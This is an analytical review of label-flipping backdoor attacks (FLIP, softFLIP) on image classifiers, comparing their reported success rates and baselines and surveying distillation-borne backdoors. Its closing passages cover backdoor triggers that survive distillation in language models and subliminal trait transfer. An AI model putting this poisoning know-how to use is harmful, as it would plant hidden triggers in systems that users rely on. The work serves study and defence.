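The product in brackets measures how similar the features of training picture i are to those of the new picture. The factor α_{i,c} is proportional to the label minus the prediction for picture i. A truck labelled "deer" has a positive factor for "deer", which is large if the network still gives that label a low probability. The truck therefore raises the deer score of every new picture with similar features, even if that picture contains something that was absent from the training pictures. When Yeh and colleagues tested the formula on a network trained on CIFAR-10, its outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the network's actual outputs.

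They also found a case with no attacker, in which a network mistook an antelope for a deer. The training images that most suppressed the correct answer showed antelopes beside other animals, but were labelled as the other animals. The network had learned from these images that things that look like small antelopes tend to be labelled as something else.

### How well the illustration fits

The linear example takes the features as given, but a real network learns them during training. If the features were raw pixels, the attacker could simply multiply each picture by the wave, pixel by pixel, and flip the trucks with the largest products. Jha and colleagues tested this as a baseline, and with 1,000 flips it succeeded barely more often than flipping random trucks. Whatever the useful trucks have in common with the wave appears only after a network has processed the pictures. The failure of the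 untrained experts also suggests this.

The features really are fixed in one setting, where the user takes a large pretrained network and trains only its last layer. The linear example then describes all of the training. FLIP's labels still planted a backdoor there, but a much weaker one, with a 40% success rate at 1,500 flips. Jha and colleagues had computed those labels with a small network of a different design, so the drop doesn't show how much of the normal attack depends on changing features.

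They also looked at the gradients directly. Besides p and u, they computed c, the gradient from the clean batch with its correct labels, and followed the angle between u and each of the other two. At first u pointed the same way as c. It had to, because the soft labels start out close to the correct ones. After about 200 batches, slightly less than one pass through the data, u turned fairly abruptly towards p, and the matching loss dropped at the same moment. (The batches here seem to be those on which FLIP adjusts its labels, not those on which a user's model trains.)

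This is the best evidence that labels can replace a trigger in the training images. It shows that, in a full network as in the linear example, the right soft labels can make a batch of clean pictures push the weights in roughly the same direction as pictures with the wave do. But it concerns soft labels, before rounding, and the weights of an expert that has already trained on the wave. The evidence that the attack also works on a user's model trained with hard labels comes from the measured success rates.

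Jha and colleagues also projected the features of four groups of pictures onto a plane: ordinary trucks, ordinary deer, trucks with the wave labelled "deer", and the pictures with FLIP's labels. The last group had begun to merge with the deer. Dey and Islam interpret this as the flipped pictures drifting into the target class during training. The merging matters a lot for defences that search a trained model's features for suspicious pictures, but it is weak evidence for how the backdoor works. A network that learns to call certain trucks "deer" has to give them features that its last layer can tell apart from those of other trucks. It would have to do the same for randomly flipped trucks, which the comparison doesn't include.

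A more direct test would measure whether the features of the trucks FLIP picks lie further in the direction of the wave's shift than other trucks' features do. Neither analysis does this. Jha and colleagues print the sixteen trucks with the highest FLIP scores next to the sixteen that the pixel baseline ranked highest, but a reader can't judge features from photographs.

### Which labels changed

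FLIP computes the score for all 50,000 pictures without reference to trucks or deer, and gives each flipped picture the wrong label with the highest logit for that picture. Dey and Islam counted the results at 1,500 flips. They used the labels released by Jha and colleagues for truck-to-deer, and generated labels with the same code for dog-to-cat.

| Attack | Flips on source-class pictures | Flips to the target label | Flips that must be both |
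|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 1,297 (86%) | 1,209 (81%) | At least 1,006 |
| Dog to cat | 1,416 (94%) | 1,499 (99.9%) | At least 1,415 |

The last column follows from the other two. Only 203 of the flips in the truck attack were on images of something other than a truck, so at least 1,006 of the 1,209 new "deer" labels must be on trucks. The attack therefore mostly relabels trucks as deer, as a person would have guessed. It mislabels about a quarter of all the trucks in the training set, and it differs from the random baseline mainly in which trucks it picks.

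The linear example suggests why the flips concentrate like this even though the method allows any change. Switching a label from one class to another changes the pull on only those two classes' weights. The expert's poisoned pictures pull on the deer weights much more than correctly labelled trucks do, and the pull is towards features that are mostly truck with some wave added. Relabelling a truck as a deer can imitate this pull, and relabelling a car or a ship as a deer might do so to a lesser degree, since these share some features with trucks. Relabelling a frog as a cat can't, because it doesn't change the pull on the deer weights. The published counts don't show what the 203 other pictures were, or which labels the 291 pictures not changed to "deer" received.

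Because of the exceptions, Dey and Islam warn that a defence can't safely assume the mislabelled images all come from one class or all carry the same wrong label.

### A property of the pictures or of the network?

Jha and colleagues found that labels computed with one network often worked on another. They take this as a hint of "an intrinsic relationship between certain flipped images and the trigger". If they are right, some truck images without the wave already resemble truck images with it, and any competent network will detect the resemblance.

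Xu and colleagues got a different result when they reran the attack. They computed the labels with a residual network, a common design for image classifiers, and the attack worked on closely related networks but on none of the other designs they tried. On a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them as a sequence, it succeeded only 3.4% of the time with 3% of the labels changed. Their version also aimed to have pictures of every class classified as the target, which is more ambitious than doing so for trucks alone, so the results aren't directly comparable.

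The linear example is consistent with both findings. In that example, how useful a truck is depends on how the network's features respond to the wave and to that truck. Networks of similar design trained on the same pictures probably learn similar features, so the same trucks will be useful against all of them. Different trucks will be useful against a network that represents stripes differently. On this view, the relationship suspected by Jha and colleagues is between the pictures, the trigger and a family of networks.

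### What it costs to compute the labels

FLIP requires little computation. Averaged over their experiments, Jha and colleagues needed about 10 minutes of GPU time to train an expert and 40 minutes to optimise a set of labels, and one of each is enough for an attack. They put the total at just under one GPU-hour, on hardware that included the 2080 Ti, a gaming graphics card. Their main experiments took longer because they used 50 experts, which alone take about eight hours to train. An attacker who wanted to check the labels before submitting them would also have to train a test model, which takes roughly 40 minutes each time.

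The estimate covers only computation. It assumes that the attacker already has all or a good share of the user's training images and can set the label of any image that FLIP selects.

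## FLIP's results on CIFAR-10 and other image benchmarks

In their main experiments, Jha and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the user's training images, network and training settings. In later experiments, they assumed the attacker knew only some of this.

In the CIFAR-10 tests, the attacker tried to make the classifier label trucks as deer when the trigger was present. The attacker changed 150, 300, 500, 1,000 or 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels (0.3% to 3%). In most tests the user trained a ResNet-32, a small residual network with about half a million weights. Jha and colleagues trained ten such models for each number of flips and averaged the results.

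All ten models learned from the same computed labels, so the reported standard errors reflect chance in the user's training but not in the attacker's computation. The paper reports three sets of results for the same setting, which give some idea of how much the attacker's computation varies. The success rates were 87.2%, 89.9% and 90.6% with 500 flipped labels, and 99.4%, 99.6% and 99.5% with 1,000.

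Jha and colleagues used three triggers. The first was the faint wave. The second, adapted from the clean-label work of Turner and colleagues, put a black-and-white patch of 3 by 3 pixels in each corner of the picture. Training randomly crops and mirrors the pictures, and the patch went into all four corners so that cropping would not remove it. The third trigger changed the colour of three single pixels.

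### The main result

These are the figures for a ResNet-32 and the wave:

| Labels flipped | Corruption rate | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 92.38% | 0.1% |
| 150 | 0.3% | 92.26% | 12.4% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 92.09% | 54.9% |
| 500 | 1% | 91.73% | 87.2% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 90.68% | 99.4% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 89.87% | 99.8% |

The headline figure comes from the row for 1,000 flips, which shows a 1.7-point loss of clean accuracy, but the paper's abstract gives the loss as 1.8 points.

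Most of the increase in attack success occurs between 150 and 500 flipped labels. The first 500 flips lower clean accuracy by 0.65 points and raise the attack success rate to 87%. The next 500 lower clean accuracy by another 1.05 points but raise the success rate by only 12 points, so an attacker who can tolerate a 13% failure rate has little reason to flip more than 500 labels.

### Comparison with cruder ways of choosing trucks

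Labelling trucks as deer makes a model misclassify some trucks as deer even without a trigger, and these errors count towards the success rate. To show that FLIP does more than cause such errors, Jha and colleagues compared it with two simpler attacks: relabelling random trucks, and relabelling the pictures that most resembled the wave pixel by pixel. The table gives success rates, with clean accuracy in brackets.

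| Labels flipped | FLIP | Random trucks | Pictures resembling the wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 87.2% (91.73%) | 7.7% (91.71%) | 9.2% (91.59%) |
| 1,000 | 99.4% (90.68%) | 16.2% (90.95%) | 17.9% (90.70%) |
| 1,500 | 99.8% (89.87%) | 23.0% (90.04%) | 32.0% (89.76%) |
| 2,500 | Not reported | 42.9% (87.64%) | 51.3% (87.84%) |
| 5,000 | Not reported | 94.9% (82.97%) | 94.8% (82.84%) |

For the same number of flipped labels, all three methods reduce clean accuracy by about the same amount. The drop seems to depend on how many labels are wrong, and the choice of images determines whether the model also learns a backdoor.

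Jha and colleagues conclude that the simpler attacks need about ten times as many flips to plant a successful backdoor. This probably overstates how well the simpler attacks work. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures of trucks, so 5,000 random flips relabel all of them. The user's model is then trained without any pictures labelled "truck" and classifies nearly every truck as a deer, with or without the wave. It gets the 1,000 test trucks wrong and does as well as before on the other nine classes, which should leave a clean accuracy of about 83%, as the table shows. The attack based on resemblance has almost the same figures, as it would if it also relabelled all the trucks.

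The smaller random attacks give similar results. With 1,000 random flips, the model classifies 143 fewer clean test pictures correctly than with no flips, and it classifies 162 of the 1,000 trucks with the wave as deer. With 1,500 random flips, it classifies 234 fewer clean pictures correctly and 230 trucks with the wave as deer. All the wrong labels are on trucks, so most of the additional errors on clean pictures are probably on trucks too, in which case the wave adds little or nothing. With 1,000 of FLIP's flips, the model classifies 170 fewer clean pictures correctly but misclassifies 994 trucks with the wave. Even if all 170 were trucks, the wave would account for more than 800 of the misclassified trucks.

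This is only an estimate, because a change in clean accuracy combines gains and losses across all ten classes. A more direct check would be to count how often each corrupted model classifies trucks without the wave as deer, but Jha and colleagues don't report that number.

A user who tests the finished model could mistake a 1.7-point fall in overall accuracy for an unlucky training run. But trucks make up only a tenth of the test images, so if they account for most of the fall, accuracy on trucks has dropped by as much as 17 points. A test that reports each class separately would show this drop.

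### Attacking every class at once

The 99.4% is for trucks only. In a harder version of the attack, the wave has to make the classifier label a picture from any of the other nine classes as a deer. Jha and colleagues computed new labels for this version using expert models trained on pictures of every class with the wave. The attack succeeded on 58.1% of pictures with 500 flips, 88.9% with 1,000 and 95.6% with 1,500. Clean accuracy was about the same as in the truck attack, at 90.79% with 1,000 flips.

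With 1,000 flipped labels, FLIP causes a CIFAR-10 classifier to label about 8,000 of 9,000 test images as deer when a wave pattern is added to them. Clean accuracy falls by only 1.6 points, so ordinary mislabelling can't explain the result. Choosing which labels to flip by how closely the images resemble the wave succeeds only 2.7% of the time with the same number of flips. That method reaches 91.1% with 20,000 flips, but clean accuracy is then down to 56.5%, so FLIP's slightly lower success rate is better evidence of a backdoor.

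### Stronger and weaker triggers

FLIP worked better with the four corner patches than with the wave. With 300 flips, the success rate was 95.3% for the patches and 54.9% for the wave. With 500 flips, the patches reached 99.6%. Jha and colleagues suggest that this is because the patches change the affected pixels strongly.

FLIP mostly failed with the three-pixel trigger. The success rate was 10.8% with 500 flipped labels, 21.2% with 1,000 and 29.9% with 1,500. Jha and colleagues call this the one trigger for which FLIP found no strong attack. The figures are compatible with no backdoor. With 1,000 flips, the model classified 212 trucks with the trigger as deer. Its clean accuracy was 90.00%, which is 238 fewer correct images than the model trained without flips in the main experiment, so ordinary errors on trucks could account for all 212.

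FLIP can't plant a backdoor for every trigger pattern. One possible reason is that the training set contains no ordinary trucks that shift a network's features the way three recoloured pixels do. But the experiment doesn't test that explanation, and the triggers also differ in how much of the image they change.

### Larger networks and more classes

Results also vary by network and dataset. Every row below uses the wave trigger, and the last column gives clean accuracy with no flipped labels and with 1,500 flipped labels.

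| Dataset | User's network | Success, 500 flips | Success, 1,000 flips | Success, 1,500 flips | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 87.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 92.4% → 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 49.0% | 81.2% | 82.4% | 94.1% → 92.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 21.4% | 48.0% | 69.5% | 93.0% → 90.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pretrained vision transformer, last layer only | 14.5% | 31.1% | 40.2% | Not reported → 94.3% |
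| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-32 | 45.4% | 82.2% | 95.2% | 79.0% → 76.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 35.8% | 81.9% | 95.3% | 82.7% → 80.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 56.0% | 56.0% or 51.8% | 57.0% | 61.6% → 60.9% |

FLIP's headline result comes from the smallest network, which is also the one it attacks most easily. ResNet-18 is much wider, despite the lower number in its name, and has about 11 million weights. VGG-19, an older design, has 144 million. On CIFAR-10, the success rate at 1,000 flipped labels falls as the networks get bigger. Size alone probably isn't the reason, because the networks also differ in design and the two residual networks give almost identical results on CIFAR-100.

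For the vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet, Jha and colleagues computed the labels with a ResNet-32. Labels computed with VGG-19 did about as well up to 1,000 flips but reached only 30.7% at 1,500. Training only the last layer of a pretrained network is a common way to build a classifier today, and such a classifier is considerably harder to attack than a small network trained from scratch.

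CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 broader groups, and Jha and colleagues used the groups because each class has only 500 training pictures. The attack made the model classify "large man-made outdoor things" as "fruit and vegetables" when the trigger was present. The source group has 2,500 training pictures, so 1,500 flips could mislabel up to 60% of it. The flips lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points, or about 230 of the 10,000 test pictures. If most of those belong to the source group, which has 500 test pictures, the model misclassifies nearly half of that group without any trigger. The trigger still makes a large difference, since the attack's success rate is 95%, but anyone who tested that group separately would notice the errors.

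On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the attack tried to make the model label tarantulas as American alligators. The success rate stops rising at 500 flips, and the paper gives two different figures for 1,000. The plateau may occur because there are only 500 training images of tarantulas. If 500 flips relabelled all of them as alligators, the model would have no tarantula class left and would label tarantulas as alligators about as often as it labels other animals correctly, around 60% of the time.

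Clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet wouldn't reveal a mislabelled class, because each class makes up one two-hundredth of the test set and can lower overall accuracy by at most half a point. At 500 flips, accuracy fell by 0.36 points. Jha and colleagues don't report which labels changed, so this explanation remains a guess, but their results are consistent with either a backdoor or a mislabelled class.

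### When the attacker guesses the wrong network

An outside annotator usually won't know what network the user plans to train. Jha and colleagues therefore computed labels with one network and trained another on them. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10 with the wave and 1,000 flips:

| Attacker's network | User trains ResNet-32 | User trains ResNet-18 | User trains VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
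| ResNet-32 | 99.4% | 86.9% | 47.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 92.9% | 81.2% | Not tested |
| VGG-19 | Not tested | Not tested | 48.0% |

Knowing the user's network didn't help much. At 1,000 flips, labels from a ResNet-32 worked as well on VGG-19 as VGG-19's own labels, though at 1,500 they did worse (63.0% against 69.5%). On ResNet-18, the ResNet-32 labels worked better than ResNet-18's own. That difference could be due to chance at 1,000 flips, but at 1,500 it is too large (98.0% against 82.4%).

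Labels from a better expert did not fix the weak results on VGG-19, so the problem seems to be how VGG-19 learns from the labels rather than how well it serves as an expert.

Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also made little difference. The attacker's experts used stochastic gradient descent, while the user's model used Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. On ResNet-32 with the wave trigger, success at 1,000 flips fell from 99.4% to 97.5%. On ResNet-18, it rose from 81.2% to 89.9%.

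When the attacker's network and optimiser both differed from the victim's, labels generated with a ResNet-32 gave a 99.2% attack success rate on a ResNet-18. Jha and colleagues were surprised that this double mismatch produced the strongest attack on ResNet-18 at every budget above 150 flips. When the labels came from a ResNet-18 and the victim was a ResNet-32, the double mismatch lowered the success rate to 83.0%.

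Switching to Adam weakened the corner-patch attacks more when there were few flips. On a ResNet-32, the switch reduced the success rate with 500 flips from 99.6% to 72.7%, but with 1,000 flips the rate under Adam was 98.2%. Models trained with Adam also had lower clean accuracy, by about 1.2 points on a ResNet-32 with 1,000 flips. Jha and colleagues give no clean accuracy for Adam without flips, so the attack may not have caused that loss.

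They conclude from these tests that the chosen labels depend more on the training data and the trigger than on any particular training run. One reason is that withholding some of the training images from the attacker weakened the attack more than changing the network did. But all the networks in the table are convolutional, which means they scan images with small filters, and all were trained from scratch on the same data. The frozen transformer was harder to attack, and Xu and colleagues had far less success when they tried FLIP on unrelated designs. The attack probably still works if the attacker guesses the wrong network from a similar family, but the evidence doesn't support a broader claim.

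### How many experts, and how long to train them

When Jha and colleagues used one expert instead of the usual 50, FLIP's success rate fell from 89.9% to 80.7% with 500 flipped labels, and from 99.6% to 98.0% with 1,000. Ten experts worked about as well as 50.

How long the experts are trained matters more, and the best length depends on how many labels the attacker can flip. The table gives success rates for a ResNet-32 with the wave trigger.

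| Passes through the data | 250 flips | 500 flips | 1,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 5.9% | 12.1% |
| 1 | 43.8% | 66.1% | 85.0% |
| 5 | 42.5% | 90.3% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 39.4% | 89.9% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 12.8% | 87.2% | 99.4% |
| 50 | 29.1% | 93.1% | 99.4% |

Jha and colleagues recommend one expert and one pass as a rule of thumb, and write that a single pass gives a stronger attack than longer training. Their figures support the claim about a single pass only for small numbers of flips. At 500 flips or more, one pass is clearly worse than five.

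Even at 250 flips, the advantage of a single pass over the 20 passes used in the main experiments is probably smaller than it looks. The 12.8% figure for 20 passes is out of line with the rows around it, and the same setting reached 54.9% with 50 more flips. A single pass is only a few points ahead of five or ten passes.

The pattern may arise because experts change quickly during the first pass, when they learn broad features that any network would learn, and the few images that best match those features are useful against almost any model. If so, more training would help the attacker rank the next several hundred images. Jha and colleagues instead attribute the pattern to later checkpoints drifting away from the user's model. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

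### An independent reproduction

Dey and Islam reproduced FLIP as the starting point for their study of defences. They trained ResNet-32 models on CIFAR-10 with 1,500 flipped labels and repeated each important run three times. For trucks and deer with the wave trigger, they got a success rate of 99.7% and a clean accuracy of 89.5%, compared with 99.8% and 89.9% originally. Their models trained on correct labels reached 92.6% accuracy, close to the original 92.4%.

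Dey and Islam's replication confirms that the published labels have the reported effect when another team trains on them. It doesn't test how FLIP chooses labels, because Dey and Islam took the truck-to-deer labels from the original release.

Their other three pairs of classes do test it, since they computed those labels themselves. Cars were classified as trucks in 99.4% of cases, dogs as cats in 94.7% and cats as dogs in 94.4%. The dog-to-cat rate is about 89 points above the natural error rate. The original CIFAR-10 experiments all used deer as the target, and these results show that the method doesn't depend on a peculiarity of trucks and deer.

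However, Dey and Islam generated the labels with the original code, so any error in that code would affect both sets of results. They also tested only one dataset, one network and one budget, 1,500 flips. Their success makes the reported 99.4% at 1,000 flips more believable, but they did not test that budget, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet or the transfer between networks.

Dey and Islam did not reproduce FLIP's original result with the patch trigger. Their attack succeeded in 32.4% of cases, compared with 99.9% in the original, although clean accuracy was almost identical at 89.9%. They stamped the patch in one corner instead of all four, changing 9 pixels instead of 36, and ran the test only once. They don't treat their result as contradicting the original, and they draw no conclusions about defences from it.

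The model from the failed run classified about 260 fewer test pictures correctly than the clean model, and it classified 324 of the 1,000 patched trucks as deer. Ordinary misclassification of trucks could therefore account for most of the apparent success, as with the three-pixel trigger. Testing FLIP with patches in one corner and in four, each with labels computed for that patch, would show whether one corner is too weak a signal or would work with matching labels.

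## softFLIP: a backdoor passed on through a teacher model's labels

Jha and colleagues built a second attack, softFLIP, for knowledge distillation. In this setting, the attacker supplies labels through a model instead of a human annotator, so FLIP's soft labels need no rounding.

### Why distillation looked like a defence

People use distillation mainly to shrink models, since a large, accurate teacher may be too slow for a phone or a sensor. For a picture of a truck, the teacher might return 90% truck, 8% automobile and 2% for everything else. The 8% helps the student learn from less data because it shows that trucks look more like cars than like frogs, which the plain label "truck" does not.

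Many users also train on the true labels. The student's loss, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Taught Well Learned Ill*, write it, is then

L = L_CE + δ · L_KD

where L_CE measures disagreement with the true labels, L_KD measures disagreement with the teacher, and δ sets the weight of the teacher. In the version that Jha and colleagues attack, the user trains on the teacher's predictions alone.

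A teacher with a conventional backdoor gives normal predictions on clean pictures, so a student that trains only on clean pictures gets only normal labels. Several researchers recommended this process, called distillation, as a way to clean a suspect model. Jha and colleagues tested it with a teacher that had a clean accuracy of 93.91% and misclassified 99.9% of pictures with the trigger. Its student reached 94.39% clean accuracy, and the attack succeeded on only 0.20% of pictures, about the rate for a model with no backdoor.

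The paper's introduction gives different figures for this test. The teacher had 99.8% attack success and 93.86% clean accuracy, and the student had 0.2% and 92.54%. Neither passage names the networks. In the main experiments, a ResNet-18 trained with correct labels reached about 94.1% clean accuracy and a ResNet-32 about 92.4%, so the student was probably a ResNet-32 in the introduction and a ResNet-18 in the other passage. The backdoor did not transfer to the student in either case.

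Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, found the same on ImageNet, which has much larger pictures and many more classes. They planted four conventional backdoors in teachers, with success rates of 96% to 100%. After distillation on clean pictures, the backdoors' success rates were below 1% in every student.

### Mixing the true label with FLIP's label

softFLIP starts from the soft labels that FLIP computes by imitating a backdoored expert's training steps. It then mixes each one with the true label:

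softFLIP label = α · (true label) + (1 − α) · (FLIP's soft label)

The attacker picks α between 0 and 1. Suppose FLIP's soft label for a truck picture is 0.30 truck, 0.60 deer and 0.10 ship. With α = 0.8, the truck weight becomes 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.86, and the deer weight becomes 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.12. Other values of α give these labels:

| α | Truck | Deer | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
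| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Flipping 1,000 labels with FLIP changes 2% of the CIFAR-10 labels. softFLIP may slightly change all 50,000, so its results shouldn't be compared with FLIP's as an attack on a small share of the data. At α = 0.8, up to a fifth of each label's weight can move to wrong classes, which could total the equivalent of 10,000 whole labels across the dataset. Jha and colleagues don't report how much weight actually moves.

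For any α above 0.5, the true class keeps more than half the weight, whatever FLIP's soft label was. A user who compares the teacher's top prediction for each training image with the correct class will therefore find no mistakes. To detect the attack, the user would have to examine the smaller weights, but a clean teacher's predictions also put some weight on wrong classes.

### How well softFLIP works

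The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy in brackets. Each figure is an average over ten models.

| α | ResNet-32, wave | ResNet-18, wave | ResNet-32, corner patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% (90.04%) | 98.7% (92.97%) | 100% (88.05%) |
| 0.4 | 100% (90.11%) | 96.0% (93.13%) | 100% (88.44%) |
| 0.6 | 99.9% (90.45%) | 95.6% (93.25%) | 100% (88.99%) |
| 0.8 | 99.0% (91.02%) | 86.1% (93.67%) | 100% (89.86%) |
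| 0.9 | 25.3% (91.95%) | 33.6% (93.91%) | 100% (90.85%) |

At α = 0.8, every label still gives the most weight to the correct class, yet a ResNet-32 classifies 990 of 1,000 trucks with the wave as deer. It correctly classifies only 136 fewer clean test pictures than a model trained on correct labels, so ordinary confusion between trucks and deer can't explain the result.

One possible explanation comes from the linear example of the trucks that lean towards stripes. If those trucks' labels assign 12% to deer, the student can fit them by raising the deer score slightly as stripes increase. A clean truck's deer score stays well below its truck score, but the wave adds far stronger stripes than any clean truck has, so the deer score may overtake the truck score. Jha and colleagues don't test this.

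The wave attack's success rate drops sharply between α = 0.8 and α = 0.9, but the corner patches still succeed every time at 0.9, so no single value of α is safe for the user. The evidence that the three-pixel trigger works remains weak. Its best success rate is 44.5%, at α = 0, where the model classifies 455 fewer clean pictures correctly than it would without an attack. Errors on ordinary trucks could account for the whole effect.

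Jha and colleagues conclude that softFLIP is stronger than FLIP, and they plot the comparison for a ResNet-18 with the wave trigger. There, softFLIP at α = 0.6 succeeds 95.6% of the time with 93.25% clean accuracy, while 1,000 hard flips give 81.2% and 92.73%. With the corner patches, however, hard labels do better over the range tested. A ResNet-32 with 500 flips has a 99.6% success rate and 91.59% clean accuracy, while softFLIP never gets above 90.85% clean accuracy with that trigger. Values of α between 0.9 and 1 might close the gap.

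Jha and colleagues also rounded the corrupted labels to single classes and varied α as before. They must have rounded before mixing, because rounding afterwards would restore every correct label once α passed 0.5. At α = 0.8, the success rate on a ResNet-32 with the wave trigger was 99.0% with or without rounding. On a ResNet-18, rounding lowered it from 86.1% to 57.3%. The small label changes spread over many pictures therefore seem to matter for the ResNet-18, while for the ResNet-32 the pictures whose top class FLIP switched are enough.

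A user who has correct labels can weaken softFLIP by also training on them. With the usual loss, giving equal weight to the true label and the teacher's label is the same as training on their average, which raises α from 0.8 to 0.9. The ResNet-32 results suggest that the wave's success rate would then drop from 99% to about 25%. But an attacker who expected this could start from α = 0.6, which averaging would raise to 0.8.

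### From a list of labels to a teacher

softFLIP produces a list of labels for pictures that the attacker already knows. In the scenario that motivates it, the attacker publishes a teacher, and the teacher has to output those labels when the user feeds it the pictures. Jha and colleagues describe no step that trains such a teacher. Their tally of computing covers experts, sets of labels and user models only. A service that recognises the pictures and looks up stored labels could deliver the attack as tested. A downloadable network would have to learn thousands of small, picture-specific deviations, and it would also have to reproduce them if the user cropped or mirrored the pictures first.

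The experiments have two more gaps. Jha and colleagues say in the introduction that they test softFLIP on a large pretrained vision transformer, but the results in the appendix are given by number of flips, so the labels in that test were hard. They also advise people who distil shared models to use a defence called SPECTRE, which they tested only against hard labels.

In *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2021) had already built an actual teacher with a backdoor that survives distillation. While training it, they trained a shadow student to imitate the user's distillation and adjusted the trigger to help the backdoor reach the shadow. Averaged over students with several architectures, the attack succeeded 94.8% of the time on CIFAR-10, 95.9% on handwritten digits and 90.2% on German traffic signs. The user chooses the images for distillation, which don't contain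 the trigger. But the attacker controls all of the teacher's training and designs the trigger, while softFLIP has to use the trigger it is given.

An optimised trigger makes the success rate harder to interpret. *BackWeak* (2025) argues that many attacks built around a simulated student rely on triggers strong enough to make even a model with no backdoor misclassify images. Such a trigger is an adversarial perturbation, a change to the input that exploits weaknesses any trained network might have, so the teacher's labels may contribute little. Applying the trigger to a student of a teacher with no backdoor tests for this. The wave passes this test, since a model trained on correct labels classifies only about one truck in a thousand as a deer when the wave is present.

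*BackWeak* instead uses a weak trigger and fine-tunes the teacher so that its outputs on ordinary pictures shift slightly, much as softFLIP's labels do. The attacker doesn't know the user's distillation data. The paper concedes that such backdoors are fragile and that thoroughly cleaning the model can remove them.

In SCAR, the attack that Chen, Li and colleagues propose, the teacher passes inspection because it classifies pictures with the trigger correctly, and the backdoor appears only in the student. The attacker simulates distillation with a surrogate student and adjusts the teacher so that it classifies pictures correctly with or without the trigger, while the surrogate classifies clean pictures correctly but gives the target class when the trigger is present. The attacker therefore has to estimate how each change to the teacher would alter a student trained on its predictions. A simpler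 approach, fine-tuning a teacher built by the method of Ge and colleagues just enough to hide the backdoor, often failed to pass the backdoor on to students.

The user's distillation pictures are clean in SCAR too, and the attacker doesn't choose them or know which distillation method the user will apply. But the attacker optimises the trigger in advance, so the objection in *BackWeak* is relevant here too. Still, a trigger that fooled every model without a backdoor would presumably fool the teacher too, but SCAR trains the teacher to resist it. Chen, Li and colleagues advise users to test the student even when the teacher has passed a backdoor check.

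### Patterns that clean pictures already contain

Distillation removes a conventional backdoor because the user's pictures never activate it. An attacker can avoid this by choosing a pattern that clean pictures already contain, as in the multi-label attack. *INK* (2023) describes a teacher with such a natural backdoor as a "poisoned labeler", because distillation then amounts to an attack through labels. The attack succeeded about as often in students as in the teacher, or more often, while four conventional attacks mostly failed. The attacker had no access to the distillation data.

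Lee and colleagues' attack, DAR (Discover-and-Relabel), chooses the pattern automatically. They compare one part of 10,000 pictures, such as the patch of 4 by 4 pixels in the bottom right corner, and pick the patch that most closely matches the 5% of pictures most similar to it there. They relabel those pictures as the target class and train the teacher. To attack, they paste the chosen patch into the corner of a new picture. A second version does the same with low spatial frequencies, which describe a picture's broad variations in brightness and colour, and relabels 3% of the pictures.

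These are the success rates on ImageNet before and after distillation on clean pictures:

| Attack | ResNet-50 teacher | ResNet-18 student | ResNet-18 teacher | Half-width ResNet-18 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | 99.1% | 0.1% | 99.0% | 0.1% |
| DAR, corner patch | 99.95% | 96.2% | 99.9% | 94.8% |
| DAR, low frequencies | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 99.0% |

The abstract claims more than 96% after distillation, which is slightly too high for the corner patch in the smaller student. The students' clean accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points.

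DAR covers the case that softFLIP leaves out, in which a real teacher model labels the student's training images and the attacker neither alters nor selects those images. The attack still depends on what the images contain. With MS-COCO photographs in place of ImageNet, it succeeded every time. With a 50-class subset of ImageNet that included the target class, the success rates were 94.7% and nearly 100%. When the subset excluded the target class, the rates were zero, which would be inevitable if the student could predict only the 50 classes it was trained on.

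The attack's success also depends on the teacher's weight in the loss. When Lee and colleagues reduced it from 0.7 to 0.5, the success rate fell from 94.8% to 52.5% with the corner patch, but only from 99.0% to 94.8% with the frequency attack. Giving the true labels more weight is therefore a partial remedy at best.

Language models show a similar pattern. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) finds that existing backdoors mostly fail to transfer when the user distils on clean text of their own choosing, because the backdoors' triggers consist of words or word fragments that rarely occur in ordinary writing. The paper then constructs triggers that do transfer.

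A student can learn a backdoor from a clean teacher if the attacker supplies some of the training images. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, 2025) adds images that carry a trigger and that a clean teacher already misclassifies as the target class. The student learns the backdoor from these misclassifications. Unlike an attack that changes only labels, this one relies on training inputs that are neither clean nor the user's own.

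### Traits that pass through unrelated outputs

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also pick up a teacher's traits from outputs unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. In the example in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a language model instructed to be obsessed with cats writes sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes starts to name cats as its favourite animal. Here the teacher writes the training text instead of labelling inputs that the user collected, and the trait is a general preference that needs no trigger.

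An experiment with handwritten digits is closer to softFLIP. Cloud and colleagues gave a digit classifier three extra outputs that stood for no digit, and trained a student to match only those three. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the student then classified more than half of the test digits correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The paper also finds that the effect occurs when all the student's weights are trained. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, therefore can't be the cause here, though it may play a role in language models.

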